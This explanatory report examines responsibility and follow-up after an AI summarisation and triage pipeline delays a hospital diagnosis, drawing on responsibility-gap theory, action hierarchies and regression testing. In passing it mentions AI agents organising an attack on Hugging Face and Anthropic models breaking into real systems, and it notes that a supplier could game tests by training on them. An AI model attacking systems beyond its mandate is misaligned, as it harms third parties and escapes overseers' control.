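*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) gives the usual conditions for holding someone responsible: they know the relevant facts, can decide freely, and have suitable alternatives. Reviewers also need to ask what the person's role required. For the hospital, suppose the records and interviews supported the findings below, and that better instructions from the digital team would have kept the symptom in the summary. A dash means the replay model did not include that actor.

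| Actor | Degree | Knowledge | Control | Duty | Reasonable alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family doctor | – | Knew the symptom, but not that software would summarise the letter | The wording of the letter | Report the symptom, which the doctor did | Perhaps a phone call |
| Digital team | 1/2 | Should have known that summaries can omit symptoms | Full, before launch | Compare summaries with letters | Test 100 past letters |
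| Summariser's supplier | – | Knew that omissions occur, but not about this use | The software, but not its use | Disclose known limits | A clearer warning |
| Scoring vendor | – | Did not know that the hospital sent summaries | The model and its manual | State what text the model needs | Flag very short texts |
| Threshold committee | 1/2 | Thought the scores came from whole letters, but could have asked | Full | Estimate how many urgent patients the change would miss | Try 0.30 on past referrals first |
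| Managers | – | Knew that nurses had forty seconds | Staffing, within a budget | Allow time for required checks | Set aside time to check a sample |
| Triage nurse | 1 | Saw no symptom and had no warning about omissions | Could upgrade, but had very little time | Open the letter, if policy required it | Mark doubtful cases for a second look |
| Consultant | 1 | Believed that the nurse had read the letters | Could upgrade, but signed 40 at once | Depends on what the signature meant | Ask what the nurse had read |
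| Regulator | – | Had assessed the scoring model alone | Approval of that model | Assess the product as described | Ask where its text would come from |

On these facts, the digital team and the committee bear the most responsibility, because they had time, control and an easy alternative. The managers bear almost as much, and their share would be larger if staff had told them that forty seconds was too short.

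The case against the nurse is weak. It would be much stronger if a colleague had warned the nurse about omissions, or if the nurse had opened the letter and seen the symptom. The consultant had less information than the nurse but more authority to ask for it. Signing without asking was a serious failing if the signature meant "reviewed", and a smaller one if it meant "release these for booking". The table has no rows for the models or the booking system because software doesn't have duties, even when it is given tasks.

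Evidence of care can change these judgements even when the outcome and the degrees stay the same. Ryan and colleagues explain that someone who diligently assessed the risks and followed accepted guidance can argue that holding them liable would be unreasonable. If the digital team had compared 500 summaries with their letters and found no omissions, it would have a good defence. A supplier may find it harder to make this argument, because engineers have not yet agreed on what counts as good practice for safe machine learning.

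Another condition comes from Baum and colleagues, who argue that a person who follows an AI recommendation can be responsible for the decision only if an explanation of the recommendation was available. The nurse got a score of 0.22 with no explanation. An explanation such as "no worrying symptoms mentioned" would have told the nurse what to check in the letter, so the nurse would have borne more responsibility. But it would not have revealed the omission, because the scoring model had only the summary.

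### The moral crumple zone

People often assign blame without applying these tests. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes accidents in which blame fell on the nearest human operator, who had limited control over an automated system. Elish calls this operator a moral crumple zone because the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

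One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor because they thought it had too much water. The control room had no direct indicator of the reactor's water level, so the operators inferred it from a separate tank, which stayed full. Managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with the clogged pipe that started the accident. Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline attributed the accident mainly to human error.

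In 2009 ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot returned control to the pilots, who let the plane stall. All 228 people on board died. The plane's nose was so high that the computer treated the sensor readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this aircraft. American news reports concentrated on the pilots.

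Elish also identifies a cause in the rules for certifying autopilots. Regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover itself causes an accident, no certificate covers that failure, and only the pilot seems to have failed. If both models worked as advertised, the hospital could likewise reason that only the nurse failed.

Her cases show that this can happen, but not how often, because she chose a few famous accidents and studied public perceptions rather than court judgments. In her counterexample, people blamed the manufacturer of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The machine had indicated to its operators that it had not delivered a dose, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiries. A late diagnosis also comes to light slowly, which may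 help the nurse avoid blame, but the nurse's login still makes them the easiest person to identify from the file.

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a specialist who judges a thyroid nodule harmless while an AI tool flags it as suspicious. Accepting the flag may lead to an unnecessary biopsy, but overriding it means extra documentation and the risk of liability if the tool was right. According to Medical Economics (2025), physicians and health systems carry most of the liability for medical AI, while manufacturers are relatively protected.

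The usual reply is that professionals have a duty to check, which a computer's recommendation doesn't remove. Even Elish thinks it reasonable to hold humans accountable, because machines can't answer to society in the same way. iatroX's guide for UK clinicians, *If AI makes a mistake, am I liable?*, reports that the medical regulator, the General Medical Council, holds doctors responsible for decisions they take with AI. Medical Protection's *How to adopt AI responsibly in your clinical practice* tells clinicians to question an AI result as they would any other investigation result.

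This reply is correct about a nurse who sees the symptom and clicks "routine" anyway, but it works less well when the hospital has already taken away the time needed to check. Matthias saw this difficulty in 2004, when he discussed a system for detecting lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist. He wrote that if every such machine could have an expert to check it, nobody would need the machine. If nurses must read every letter, the summaries save them little time. If they don't have to, the hospital has accepted that some omissions will get through, and it is responsible for that choice. Medical Protection advises clinicians to double-check some results or make sure that their organisation does, which is a duty people can carry out.

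### Whether anyone can compute responsibility

Hu and colleagues try to combine causation, foresight and duty in one calculation. They start with each party's causal contribution, κ:

κ = probability of the harm given what happened − probability of the harm without that party's decisions

A party's responsibility is proportional to κ if the party could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and is zero otherwise. Any remainder goes to the institutions that could have closed the gap, for example through standards or monitoring, so the total is always 1. The "responsibility tensor" is a three-way table with an entry from 0 to 1 for each party, each harm and each dimension of responsibility, such as law or professional duty. A party's overall share is a weighted average across the dimensions.

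This calculation fails at the first step in the hospital case. If the reviewers remove only the committee's decision, or only the digital team's, the referral is still routine, so each has a κ of 0. Both would escape responsibility, and any individual share would fall on the nurse and the consultant. But if the reviewers treat the hospital as one party and remove both decisions at once, κ becomes 1, so the result depends on how they divide the parties. Hu and colleagues want to prevent people from using complexity to escape responsibility, but Chockler and Halpern's formula works better for this case.

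The equations also don't determine the size of the institutions' share. If the nurse and the consultant have equal κ, they could get 50 per cent each, or 30 per cent each with 40 per cent left for the institutions. The nurse's share depends on the weights too. If the nurse's entries are 0.2 for following standards and 0.6 for professional duty, equal weights give a share of 0.4, while weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give 0.28.

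Hu and colleagues acknowledge some of this. They call κ a "theoretical anchor" that nobody observes directly, and they say that filling in the tensor requires human judgement about foresight, authority and obligation. Their experiments tested the narrower question of whether trained software monitors could predict from an AI agent's early steps that the agent would fail its task. The monitors did much better than chance on four sets of test tasks.

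In the worked example, an agent enters a poorly targeted search about a quarter of the way through a web task, a pattern associated with a 51 per cent risk of failure. The example attributes the poor search to the developer of the agent's search skill, who had not specified the skill's limits. But a step that predicts failure may not have caused it, and the example doesn't quantify anyone's responsibility.

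Critics may also object that no single set of weights is fair to people with different values. Hu and colleagues answer that explicit weights at least make the disagreement visible. That is a good argument for using the tensor as a worksheet in which the hospital must give a reason for every entry, but not for treating the final number as a finding.

Once reviewers agree on a causal model, they can compute whether an outcome depended on an act, but not how much a nurse should notice in forty seconds. Beckers offers a formal definition of moral responsibility that requires both causation and awareness of the possible consequences, extends it to degrees, and compares it with two rival definitions. Such definitions can expose inconsistency, for example in a report that counts the nurse as a cause but not the committee. Choosing between the definitions is still partly a moral decision.

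### The dispute over responsibility gaps

Matthias argued that society cannot justly hold anyone responsible for some harms, and he called this a responsibility gap. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. The maker of an ordinary machine passes control to the user through the operating manual, which describes how the machine will behave. The user is responsible if a candle burns down a house, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes.

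A machine that keeps learning changes its own rules during use, so neither the maker nor the user can predict what it will do. Matthias imagines an adaptive lift that leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have foreseen this, and the executive only pressed a button. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or face the responsibility gap.

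The argument is weakest in its use of "predict". Anyone who tested the summariser on enough letters could have predicted that it would drop symptoms from some of them, even if nobody could have predicted that it would drop this symptom from this letter. The digital team only needed to know that such omissions would happen. Matthias himself allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lift without properly advertising its dangers.

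Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, rejects the idea of a responsibility gap. *The risks of autonomous machines* argues that harm from an autonomous machine is either blameless or indirectly the fault of people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, call the concept of a responsibility gap incoherent and prefer to speak of control gaps, in which an agent's actual control differs from the control it should have. Königs challenges those who worry about responsibility gaps to explain when these gaps occur and why they would matter.

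Baum and colleagues defend the worry with the example of a hiring system that ranks a Black woman last because of her race and gender. Blaming the developer would be unfair if nobody could have foreseen the bias. Also, if only the developer were responsible, the many companies using the system would have little reason to check its rankings.

Ryan and colleagues reject the argument that responsibility gaps should be left alone because a gap can be welcome when it spares people unfair blame. They reply that in practice the operator may get the blame anyway.

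The critics have the better case about the hospital. The table of actors lists several people and organisations that could have acted differently, so the problem is closer to too many responsible parties than too few. Matthias's argument is stronger for the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because nobody had told them to organise an attack. But people at OpenAI had still chosen to run tens of thousands of agents on shared infrastructure.

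Another kind of gap may remain. *Responsibility gaps*, a survey of the debate, defines a responsibility gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility leading theories can assign and how much people strongly feel someone should bear. The hospital could have such a gap even if everyone listed in the table made a mistake, because, as Thompson noted, small mistakes may add up to much less than the harm.

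### Which gaps better records can close

*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes replacing the concept of a responsibility gap with two others, epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments. Records mainly help with epistemic gaps, in which someone may be responsible but others can't establish who. They don't provide the time or authority that the nurse lacked.

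Santoni de Sio (2021) distinguishes four gaps, and records would help with each to a different extent:

| Gap | In the hospital | What better records could do |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability: nobody seems to deserve the blame | Several people each made a small mistake | Show what each knew and could have done, but not make the mistakes bigger |
| Moral accountability: people can't explain their part in events | The nurse can't say why the score was 0.22 | Preserve the nurse's reasons, but not explain the model |
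| Public accountability: citizens can't get an explanation from an institution | The patient can't find out why the wait was 14 weeks | Supply most of the explanation |
| Active responsibility: people don't recognise or carry out their duties in advance | Nobody tested the two models together | Reveal that nobody had this job |

When AI agents delegate to one another in a chain, even the factual question of who caused an outcome remains a largely open problem, according to Nian and colleagues.

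Keeping more records can also make blame less fair. If the hospital starts logging every click the nurse makes, while the committee still writes only "threshold raised to 0.30" in its minutes, the next reviewers could find ten possible mistakes by the nurse and none by the committee.

Sometimes a good record will show that everyone took reasonable care. If the digital team had tested the summaries thoroughly, the committee had tried the new threshold on past referrals, and the nurse and consultant had made the checks their roles required, the reviewers should say that nobody was to blame. The hospital would still owe the patient an explanation, and perhaps compensation.

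## Turning findings into changes

The review of the late diagnosis will protect other patients only if the hospital changes something as a result. Research on patient safety suggests that many hospitals respond to an incident by retraining staff or rewriting a policy, and seldom find out whether the change helped.

### Weak, medium and strong actions

Many reviewers rank their proposals with the action hierarchy, which the US Department of Veterans Affairs developed in 2001 from a similar ranking in workplace safety. *RCA2 Improving Root Cause Analyses and Actions to Prevent Harm*, guidance from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), ranks actions by how much they rely on people remembering to do a task correctly:

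| Strength | Kinds of action | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger | Redesigned equipment, simpler processes, designs that make the wrong act impossible | Tubes that cannot physically connect to the wrong device |
| Intermediate | Checklists, more staff, software changes, independent repetition | Two nurses calculate a high-risk dose separately |
| Weaker | Training, new policies, warnings, double checks | One person calculates a dose and another reviews it |

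The consultant's signature was a weak action because it double-checked a grade the nurse had already accepted. A banner saying "AI summaries may omit symptoms" would also be weak. IHI accepts that weak actions are often necessary, but wants every review to produce at least one intermediate or stronger action.

Researchers have counted how often this happens. In *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation*, Lea, Lawton and colleagues (2023) gathered 4,579 recommendations from hospital investigations in six countries. They could place 3,262 in the hierarchy, and another 656 were too vague to classify. In *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?*, Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues (2025) read 300 Australian investigations of very serious incidents. In *From safety science to operational reality*, Peerally, Sutton and colleagues (2026) classified 39 recommendations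 that England's national healthcare investigator had made to national bodies.

| Study | Strong | Medium | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lea and colleagues | 6.8% | 28.2% | 65.0% |
| Bowditch and colleagues | 6% | 51% | 43% |
| Peerally and colleagues | None | 3 of 39 | 36 of 39 |

The Australian figures look better than they are because more than a third of the medium classifications were for reviewing or improving an existing policy, which may involve little more than editing a document.

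Rating a recommendation "weak" is a prediction, not a measurement. Lea and colleagues found minimal evidence for ranking recommendations by strength in healthcare, and none of the 11 studies they reviewed fully tracked whether incidents happened again. A tube that fits only one socket plausibly works better than a reminder, but nobody has shown that a hospital with twice as many strong recommendations harms fewer patients.

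### Why reviewers settle for weak actions

Reviewers tend to propose changes to whatever they have examined most closely, which is usually the staff. Of the contributing factors that Bowditch and colleagues classified in the Australian reports, 47 per cent concerned people, such as their decisions or communication, although investigators said in almost every report that they took a systems approach. Investigators often rely on interviews and documents, and seldom watch people do the work.

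People can recognise a strong action when somebody else has written it. In the outcome-bias experiment by Lea and colleagues, participants chose from a list with equal numbers of punitive, weak, medium and strong recommendations, and 29 per cent of their choices were strong. They didn't have to devise the actions, pay for them or persuade a manager to accept them. This may explain much of the difference from real reviews.

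The English investigators told Peerally and colleagues that they had softened recommendations after recipients called them unachievable. Recipients complained that nobody had measured the problem or the cost of solving it. They also received too many recommendations to act on. One register for maternity and newborn care alone lists 708 recommendations, according to *Recommendations but no action* (2024), a report from the same national investigator, HSSIB. The report also says that few recommendations require a formal response and hardly anyone monitors what happens next.

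Experts disagree about how specific a recommendation should be. Macrae (2025), in *Why safety recommendations don't (always) work*, warns that a ready-made solution can stop recipients working out their own, and that mandatory instructions encourage box-ticking. Britain's air accident investigators now state the risk and the result they want, and leave the solution to the recipient. But the recipients Peerally and colleagues interviewed wanted recommendations to include costs and clear responsibilities. The hospital's reviewers could combine these approaches. They know their own triage software well enough to specify a change to it, but they should describe the risk to the vendor and ask how it will respond.

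### Recommendations for the hospital

The review team could make a recommendation at each level:

| Strength | Recommendation | How to test that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Remind nurses by email to open the letter before accepting "routine" | Count the letters opened in the first week and again after three months |
| Medium | Add a second triage nurse at busy times, so that each referral gets two minutes | Compare the rota and the time spent on each referral with the target |
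| Strong | Score the whole letter, restore the 0.25 threshold, and have the software block any later change until staff have tried it on past referrals | Compare the scored text with the scanned letter, and attempt an untested change in a copy of the system |

The strong recommendation is to use both the whole letter and the old threshold, because neither change alone made this referral urgent in the replay. The hierarchy ranks types of action, and even an action of a strong type can fail to address the cause.

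These tests are process measures, which show whether the hospital made the change. IHI also recommends outcome measures, which show whether the change worked. For all three recommendations, a specialist could read a random sample of "routine" letters, without seeing the score, and count the patients who should have been urgent. But if that is one patient in 200, the hospital would need to sample more than 9,000 letters before the change and as many afterwards to have a good chance of detecting a drop by half. Staff can learn more quickly by running past referrals with known outcomes through the new settings.

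They should also measure how long urgent patients wait. A lower threshold puts more people in the urgent queue, and without extra appointments the hospital might just move the delay from one group to another.

IHI says that one person, not a committee, should be responsible for each action. That person should have the authority and resources to act, and the action should have a completion date. Peerally and colleagues would add a named team, because they think accountability is fragile when it rests on one individual. For the strong recommendation, the head of the digital team could be responsible, and the named team could include a triage nurse and a member of the threshold committee. If senior managers reject the proposal, they should record why and ask the reviewers for an alternative.

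### What the hospital can learn from overrides

One incident can't show how often the software is wrong or how well nurses correct it. For that, the hospital has to compare many decisions. Suppose the software labels 1,000 referrals "routine". The nurses accept 900 of these labels and upgrade the other 100 patients to urgent:

| Nurse's decision | Referrals | Patients known to have needed urgent care | Share |
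|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted "routine" | 900 | 9 | 1% |
| Upgraded to "urgent" | 100 | 30 | 30% |

The nurses' overrides gave early appointments to 30 patients who were urgent and 70 who were not. Urgent cases were 30 times as common in this group as among the rest. A manager who concluded that 70 per cent of the overrides were mistakes, and told nurses to trust the software more, would overlook this difference. Whether finding the 30 urgent patients justified the 70 unnecessary early appointments depends on what else the clinic could have done with those appointments.

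The figure of 1 per cent is even more misleading. Specialists saw all the upgraded patients within two weeks, but the hospital learned about the nine others only because they came back as emergencies. Some patients may have gone elsewhere or still be waiting. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which the decision determines which outcomes people can see. A bank likewise can't see whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid a loan.

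To correct for this, specialists could read the original letters for a random 300 of the 900 accepted referrals. If they judge 10 of those patients urgent, the best estimate for all 900 is 30, with a plausible range of about 15 to 55. By that estimate, the software would have mislabelled about 60 of the 1,000 patients, and the nurses would have caught about half of those errors.

A specialist's reading of a letter is a judgement, not an outcome, so the hospital could learn more by giving early appointments to a few randomly chosen "routine" patients each month. It should record what specialists find at the appointment, not just whether patients later get worse, because good early treatment can make an upgrade look unnecessary.

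### Confidence and lost information

The hospital can also check the confidence figures in the nurses' decision logs. Suppose specialists review 500 randomly chosen entries. They agree with 380 of the 400 grades logged at 90 per cent confidence, but with only 50 of the 100 logged at 70 per cent. A second nurse who read every letter in the less confident group would handle a fifth of the referrals but see 50 of the 70 disputed grades. This would stop working if nurses began to enter 90 per cent to avoid the extra step, so the hospital would have to repeat the specialist review.

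Staff can find where information repeatedly disappears by following the same items through each handoff. They might take 200 letters that each mention one worrying symptom, and count how many of the symptoms remain after scanning, in the summary and on the nurse's screen. If scanning loses 3, the summariser loses 24 and the display loses 2, the summariser should be fixed first. Repeating the count a month after a repair would show whether it had worked.

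Bowditch and colleagues argue for combining data from many incidents because patterns of this kind are hard to see in a single incident. Berkhout and colleagues similarly hope that hospitals will use rules extracted from their decision logs when they revise protocols.

### Turning an incident into a test

Software engineers often turn a fault into a regression test, which they run on every later version to check that the fault hasn't returned. The hospital can do the same with the referral letter:

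1. Remove anything that identifies the patient, and check that the current summariser still omits the symptom from the altered letter.
2. Write down what a correct result must contain. The summary has to mention the symptom, but the wording can vary.
3. Create variants, with the symptom on another page, in different words or replaced by a different symptom.
4. Add letters with no worrying symptom, because a summariser that raised an alarm about everyone would otherwise pass.
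5. Run each letter many times, since the output can vary, and set the pass rate in advance.
6. Run the whole pipeline as well as the summariser, and check the final label, which a better summary may not change.

The hospital should run the tests before each planned update, and also at regular intervals between updates in case a supplier changes its model without notice.

Passing the test shows that the new version handles these letters, but not that it is safe in general. A supplier could train a model on the exact examples without fixing the wider fault, so the hospital should withhold some variants from the supplier. Incidents also reveal situations that nobody thought to test, as Anthropic found after its models broke into real systems.

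### Debriefs and after-action reviews

Teams can also learn from debriefs, or after-action reviews, in which people go over a specific recent event, compare what they expected with what happened, and decide what to do differently. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) combined 46 samples totaling 2,136 teams and individuals. Debriefs improved performance by 0.67 standard deviations on average, or 0.54 without three unusually large results. The average session lasted about 18 minutes.

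The reported improvement of about 25 per cent from debriefs is based on an effect size of 0.67. That matches a move from the 50th to the 75th percentile of the comparison group, so it doesn't mean that a nurse who attends debriefs would make 25 per cent fewer mistakes.

Keiser and Arthur's (2020) *A meta-analysis of the effectiveness of the after-action review (or debrief)* found a larger average effect of 0.79 across 61 studies of 915 teams and 3,499 individuals. It included more kinds of outcome, such as attitudes and knowledge, so the two averages are not directly comparable. It also found that objective records of the event, such as video, consistently helped, whereas Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found little difference between debriefs with and without multimedia aids.

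The evidence for debriefs is good when a team practises a task, talks about it and tries again, but much weaker for an AI pipeline. Only 6 of the 46 samples in the earlier analysis came from real work rather than simulations, and many studies did not assign people to debriefs at random. QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews* (2021), a research summary for child welfare agencies, also notes that most rigorous studies took place in training. There may be almost no evidence for whole systems. *Getting the most from after action reviews to improve global health security* reports no known systematic research on how such reviews affect preparation for public health emergencies.

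The people in the hospital's pipeline work for several organisations and may never meet, and might discuss a referral months after handling it. A language model won't learn from their discussion unless somebody changes its instructions, training or surrounding software. The results also don't cover private decision journals or disciplinary meetings, because Tannenbaum and Cerasoli counted only discussions that were meant for learning and drew on more than one source of information.

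Still, a weekly debrief would take little staff time. Nurses, a consultant and someone from the digital team could compare five letters with their summaries and grades, including some from cases that ended well. The digital team should be there because it can change the instructions and the nurses can't.

### Sharing lessons through incident databases

Another hospital using the same summariser could learn from this case before one of its own patients is diagnosed late. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database gather reports of harm from AI, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria in 2025. The OECD distinguishes an AI incident, which has led to harm, from an AI hazard, which plausibly could. The missing symptom in this case led to an incident if the delay made the patient's illness worse, but it would have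 been a hazard if the family doctor had noticed the mistake in time.

A common format makes reports easier to compare, but they will still lack any evidence that hasn't been released. Ezell and colleagues point out that public databases rely largely on voluntary disclosures and public information, and usually omit sensitive material such as an agent's reasoning trace. In May 2025, for example, xAI's chatbot Grok raised claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The replies were public, but their cause, a change to the chatbot's standing instructions, became known only when the company released a statement.

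A public entry on the hospital case might read "AI triage delays diagnosis", with a date and a description of the harm. It would probably leave out the model versions, the instructions, the threshold and what was on the nurse's screen. Without those details, another hospital couldn't tell whether it had the same fault. People also can't calculate a failure rate from such entries, because they don't include the referrals that went well. A product may appear often only because many people use it or journalists write about it.

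Some of the missing detail has to stay confidential to protect patients or to keep attackers from exploiting a fault. Mandatory reports to regulators can include more, but other hospitals may never see them. The hospital could instead publish the product's name and version, a description of the failure, and an invented letter that reproduces it. Another hospital could test its own summariser on that letter right away. The supplier could train on the published letter, so the first hospital should keep other variants of the letter private and use those to check the repair.
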